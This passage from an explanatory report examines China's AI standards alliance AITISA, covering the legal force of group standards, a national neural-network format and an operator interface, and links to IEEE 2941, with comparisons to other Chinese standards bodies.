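IEEE, an international engineering association, approved a project on large-model evaluation in September 2023, well before the Chinese texts came out, and the project was still active in January 2026. IEEE's *Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2023) lists "versatility, intelligence, efficiency, and safety" as its principles. The project also covers the algorithms developers use to train and fine-tune a model, while the Chinese national standard concentrates on the finished model's abilities. The project's public summary doesn't describe how it would measure safety.

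A general evaluation standard from AITISA would therefore be one of many. AITISA would probably add more with tests for agents, deception or loss of control, because the national standard does not cover these.

### Open-source AI

AITISA would have the most experience with open-source AI, since it organised OpenI. A useful standard would need to define what a developer must release before calling a model open. A developer could publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) but withhold the training code, data or documentation. Long and colleagues found that Chinese companies rarely release training data with their open models, so a definition that required it would exclude many of these models. The standard would also need to specify whether a licence may restrict commercial use or particular users.

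China's standards planners had a commercial reason to care about open source. The white paper that CSET translated calls a de facto standard, a technology so widely used that others have to conform to it, the "assassin's mace" of industry competition. It recommends creating such standards partly through work around the open-source community, an approach that depends more on wide use than on a formal definition of openness.

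CESA's first list of group-standard projects for 2025 includes a related standard, a method for assessing the open-source influence of large-model technology, which is planned to take six months. The main drafters include CESI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the OpenAtom Foundation, which supports open-source projects in China. Influence is different from openness, since a model can be very influential even if its developer keeps the training data secret. The list gives only the title, schedule and main drafters, so it isn't clear how the method would measure influence or whether it would grade openness at all.

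The next project on that list, on large models for basic education, has since become T/CESA 1438-2025. The 13 new standards that CESA announced with it do not include the open-source project, which CESA may have published separately.

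## What force do AITISA's standards have, and how does it compare with China's other AI standards bodies?

An AITISA standard is not legally binding by itself. It gains legal force only if a contract, a company's public promise or a government rule refers to it, or if the state turns it into a national standard. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened to an AITISA standard. Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University have helped write national and international standards in areas close to the alliance's work, but through other bodies.

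### The law on group standards

China has five classes of standard: national, industry, local, group and enterprise. Under the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies have to follow only the mandatory national standards, which are reserved for matters such as health, safety, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails one.

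All other standards are voluntary, including recommended national standards, which are marked GB/T, so the legal difference between a group standard and a GB/T standard is smaller than you might expect from their names. They differ mainly in who writes them. A technical committee or expert panel with "broad representation" drafts and reviews a GB/T standard, and a state authority issues it. A group standard needs only an open, transparent and fair process among the organisations that take part.

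Article 18 of the law encourages institutes, associations, chambers of commerce, federations and "industrial technology alliances" to write group standards. Members adopt a standard by agreement, or the group offers it to the public for voluntary use. More detailed rules replaced a trial version in January 2019. According to ANSI's *China Releases Finalized Version of Management Regulation for Association Standards* (2019), the Standardization Administration and the Ministry of Civil Affairs issued them jointly. The ministry registers China's social organisations, so if AITISA is only an agreement among its members, it may need a registered partner to publish its standards, which could explain why they are hard to find.

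A group standard may not set requirements below those of a mandatory national standard. If it does, the authorities can order the group to correct it and then repeal it if the group does nothing. Nobody may use a group standard to shut out competitors either, and China's anti-monopoly law covers violations.

### How a voluntary standard gains weight

The simplest way to make a standard binding is through a contract. For example, a hospital buying image-analysis software could require the supplier to deliver the model in a particular standard format. If the supplier delivered something else, the hospital could sue for breach of contract, even though no law required the format.

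A company can also bind itself to a standard. Companies must announce which standards they follow, and they are liable under civil law if their products fall short of a standard they have announced. A chipmaker that advertised compliance with an AITISA standard would therefore take on a risk that a competitor that had never adopted the standard would not face.

Government bodies can add to the pressure to follow group standards. Article 29 of the 2019 rules, in SESEC's translation, encourages them to use group standards in industrial policy, procurement, testing, certification and bidding. If a city required everyone bidding to build its computing centre to meet a group standard, a supplier could still ignore the standard, but it could not win the contract.

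Under Article 28, the group that issued a standard can also apply to convert it into a national, industry or local standard if it has worked well in practice and meets the requirements for the new class. Conversion gives the standard more status but usually leaves it voluntary, because converted standards are usually recommended ones.

The government is tightening control over group standards. Science and Technology Daily's *从“指南”到“规范”* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, 8,048 social organisations had registered on the national platform and China had more than 131,000 group standards, about 16 for each organisation. In the first half of the year, trial programmes in Guangdong and four other places abolished 6,671 group standards that broke the rules. A new national standard on how organisations should write group standards takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires at least three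 member organisations to lead each proposal, and each group to stay within the scope of its charter or registration.

China National Radio's *团体标准有新规！* (2026) reports the official complaint that some group standards are "many but not refined, fast but not good". Twelve scientific societies, not including AITISA, had already promised in June to improve. Gao Yali's *12家科技社团发起团体标准高质量发展行动倡议* (2026) lists the abuses they pledged to end, which include writing standards for profit, charging improper fees and breaking mandatory standards. They also agreed to review every standard in use for more than three years.

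### A common format for neural networks

A trained neural network consists of operations, the connections between them, and the weights. PyTorch, MindSpore and other frameworks store these differently, so a model saved in one often won't open in another. Converting directly between n frameworks takes n(n − 1) converters, one for each direction between each pair. If the frameworks share a common format, each needs one converter to write it and one to read it, or 2n in total. For six frameworks, that is 12 converters instead of 30.

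GB/T 42382.1-2023 is China's national format for convolutional neural networks, a type widely used for images. The standard, *Information technology …* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2023), took effect in October 2023 and runs to about 250 pages. Nearly 70 of them define how to write down a model and what each part means. The definitions matter because two converters can read the same file and still handle an operation differently. Frameworks don't have to support the format themselves, since a separate conversion tool is enough.

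The standard also covers compression. One method is quantisation, which replaces precise weights with small whole numbers. In a simple version, the software divides each weight w by a scale s and rounds the result:

$$q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s \times q$$

If a weight w is 0.237 and the scale s is 0.01, the file stores 24, and the receiving program recovers 0.24. Storing 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones cuts the space for the weights by about three-quarters but introduces small errors. The receiving program needs the scale and the rounding method, so a format for compressed models has to record how to reverse the compression. GB/T 42382.1 also covers pruning, which removes less useful parts of a network, and encrypting finished models.

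Users of the format may have to pay for patent licences. The standard lists patents that may cover parts of it, and the holders, including Peking University, Huawei and Baidu, have promised to negotiate licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

AITISA is not among the standard's listed drafters. Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory are listed first, and the Zhongguancun audiovisual alliance is also included. The individual drafters include Gao Wen, whose slides describe AITISA's structure. The national information technology committee, TC28, proposed the standard and manages it. There is no sign that it was converted from an AITISA group standard.

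### From the national format to IEEE 2941

The international counterpart, IEEE 2941-2021, came out in March 2022, a year before the Chinese standard, but it probably drew on the Chinese work rather than the reverse. When IEEE (2020) announced the working group, it said the group would build on part of China's national series on neural network representation and compression.

The plans for later parts also match. The national series is to have a second part on large pre-trained models and a third on graph neural networks, which process data about connected things, such as users of a social network. IEEE lists draft standards on the same two subjects, P2941.3 and P2941.4. The working group's chair, Yonghong Tian, also helped draft the national standard.

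The announcement names Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University, Huawei and Baidu as the main sources of founding members. It does not mention AITISA, but this is weak evidence that the alliance had no role. People join the group as individuals, so an AITISA expert would probably have been listed under a university or company. The shared authors don't show that AITISA contributed either, because these institutions had enough experts to write both standards without it.

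A third text, *Representation and compression methods of artificial intelligence models* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, covers much of the same ground. It has chapters on representing models, compressing them and packaging them for distribution, including encryption. It may be based on the Chinese work, but similar contents alone don't establish that.

### The operator interface

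AITISA is more clearly connected to the operator interface, because the project's name, aitisa_api, includes its acronym. The project aims to set a standard interface between AI frameworks and different kinds of chip. GitLink's *Standard APIs for AI operations* describes it as open-source code for checking that the interface is workable and defining precisely what each operator does. With a shared interface, a framework could request a convolution in the same way on an Nvidia or Huawei chip, and each chipmaker would supply its own fast version.

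The README uses convolution as its example. A developer downloads and compiles the code, then runs a program called conv_test. The README does not list the settings that the alliance's convolution takes, but any interface of this kind has to fix several. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The interface needs to specify the image, the filter, how far the filter moves each time (the stride) and how many rows and columns of zeros to add around the edges (the padding). For a square image of width I and a filter of width K, with stride S and padding P on every side, the output width is

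$$O = \left\lfloor \frac{I + 2P - K}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

With an image 224 pixels wide, a filter of width 3, a stride of 2 and padding of 1, the output is 112 wide. Without padding it is 111, and a later layer that expects 112 may fail. An error is harder to notice when one program adds zeros on both sides of the image and another adds them only on the right and at the bottom. Both outputs are 112 wide, but their values differ because the filter lands on different pixels. An interface standard therefore has to define the exact calculation as well as the names of the settings.

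A copy of the code on OpenI has 18 test files, with operators for tasks such as multiplying matrices, normalising data and reshaping arrays. The files last changed in about 2021. This was a working prototype, but the test files don't show whether any chipmaker used the interface in a product.

### Did the code lead to IEEE 2989?

IEEE's web address for number 2989 now leads to IEEE 2941.1-2022, a standard for AI operator interfaces. IEEE probably renumbered the project when adding it to the 2941 family. IEEE (2023) dates the project's approval to March 2021 and the standard's publication to March 2023.

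The IEEE standard covers nearly the same subject as aitisa_api, and the timing fits. It defines the function, inputs and outputs of common operators, and it comes from the same working group as the format standard. Someone in that group very likely knew about the alliance's code.

But IEEE's public description mentions neither AITISA nor the code. It also lists separate groups of operators for basic mathematics, neural networks and machine learning, while the code's tests cover mostly the first two. The code may have been an early version of the IEEE standard, a way to test its ideas, or a parallel project by some of the same people. An early version seems plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Comparing the two sets of function definitions line by line would test this much better than comparing dates or names.

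Work on the problem continued in China after the IEEE standard. In July 2025, the Shenzhen Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *神经网络通用开发环境接口规范* (2025), a draft group standard, included its own "platform-independent operator layer". The draft has the number T/AII 009 on its cover and T/AII 010 in a page header, a small example of the haste that officials complain about.

### AITISA and the other standards bodies

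AITISA's nearest equivalent, the AIIA, has better connections to government. A former vice-minister of industry chairs its strategic committee. In February 2026, SESEC reported that the AIIA had 1,439 members supporting 45 working groups, and that it had published 58 technical specifications in 2025. It presented version 2.0 of its AI safety benchmark at its February meeting.

The two alliances' interests overlap on chips. Luong and Arnold found that the AIIA wanted authoritative third-party platforms such as itself, not private companies, to lead the standardisation of AI chips. An operator interface would be an important part of that work.

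TC28/SC42, the AI subcommittee of the national information technology committee, works on national standards. Its model and algorithm group studies development frameworks and open platforms, which is close to AITISA's work. Wu Wenjun of Beihang University leads the group, with deputies from Baidu and the computer-vision company Megvii, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Model and Algorithm Working Group*. Another group in the subcommittee works on trustworthiness, including risk assessment, robustness and privacy.

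TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, covers the security of AI systems and data, the area where an AI standard is most likely to become compulsory. One mandatory national standard in this area, GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content, took effect in September 2025.

The industry ministry has an AI standards committee that covers large models, computing hardware, applications and safety. The ministry's plan for the committee, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, places the secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The academy's staff also hold leading roles in the AIIA, so AIIA specifications can easily reach the people who manage industry standards. AITISA has no documented link of this kind.

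| Body | Who stands behind it | What it produces | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITISA | No confirmed sponsor; close ties to Peng Cheng Laboratory | Group standards and open-source code | Voluntary |
| AIIA | Four central agencies led its founding; close ties to the industry ministry | Technical specifications, tests and reports | Voluntary |
| TC28/SC42 | Standardization Administration | National standards, mainly GB/T | Mostly recommended |
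| TC260 | Standardization Administration, with the Cyberspace Administration | National security standards | Recommended (GB/T) or mandatory (GB) |
| Industry ministry's AI committee | The ministry, with its academy as secretariat | Industry standards | Recommended |

### Are alliance standards marginal?

AITISA's standards are arguably marginal, because a single voluntary text among 131,000 is easy to ignore and the state can now produce AI standards quickly without an alliance. Yicai's *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (2026) reports that China issued more than 40 national AI standards between the start of 2025 and late June 2026. They include tests for AI servers, a series on large models and a grading system for smart devices that is meant partly to expose products that are not really intelligent.

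This was fast compared with the government's own target. The industry ministry (MIIT) and three other agencies called for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 in their *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). National standards alone nearly reached that number in 18 months, so China has probably passed the target with industry standards included. In August 2026 a vice-minister gave a much higher figure of nearly 200 "key" AI standards, according to Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026). The report doesn't define "key" or specify which classes of standards the figure covers, so it can't be compared directly with the 40.

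The opposing view is that alliances try out ideas that the state later adopts. Chinese policy supports this view. Science and Technology Daily describes group standards as a way to explore new technologies before the mature ones move up to industry or national standards. The trustworthiness working group in TC28/SC42 offers some evidence that this happens. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group* lists two group standards from the China Electronics Standardization Association among the working group's achievements, one on assessing deep-learning algorithms and one on testing machine-learning systems. Both predate the working group's creation in August 2020, so it apparently began with existing group standards and went on to plan further work.

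AITISA's two cases give this view less support. In the first, experts close to the alliance took their ideas into national and international standards, but they did so by working directly in the national committee and IEEE. In the second, a prototype carries the alliance's name and a later IEEE standard covers the same subject, but no document connects them. The 2024 guidelines list both model formats and operator libraries as subjects for standards, which suggests that AITISA's partners picked useful problems, though any developer who had tried to move a model between chips would have seen the same need.

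Alliances can still help after a standard comes out. The industry ministry's plan for its committee gives alliances a role in publicising standards and training companies to use them. AITISA's trade fair and developer events would suit this work. But the state no longer seems to need alliances to set standards first, even on new subjects. In June 2026 it released seven national standards on connecting AI agents to one another, according to Yicai's *AI进化速递丨《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (2026).
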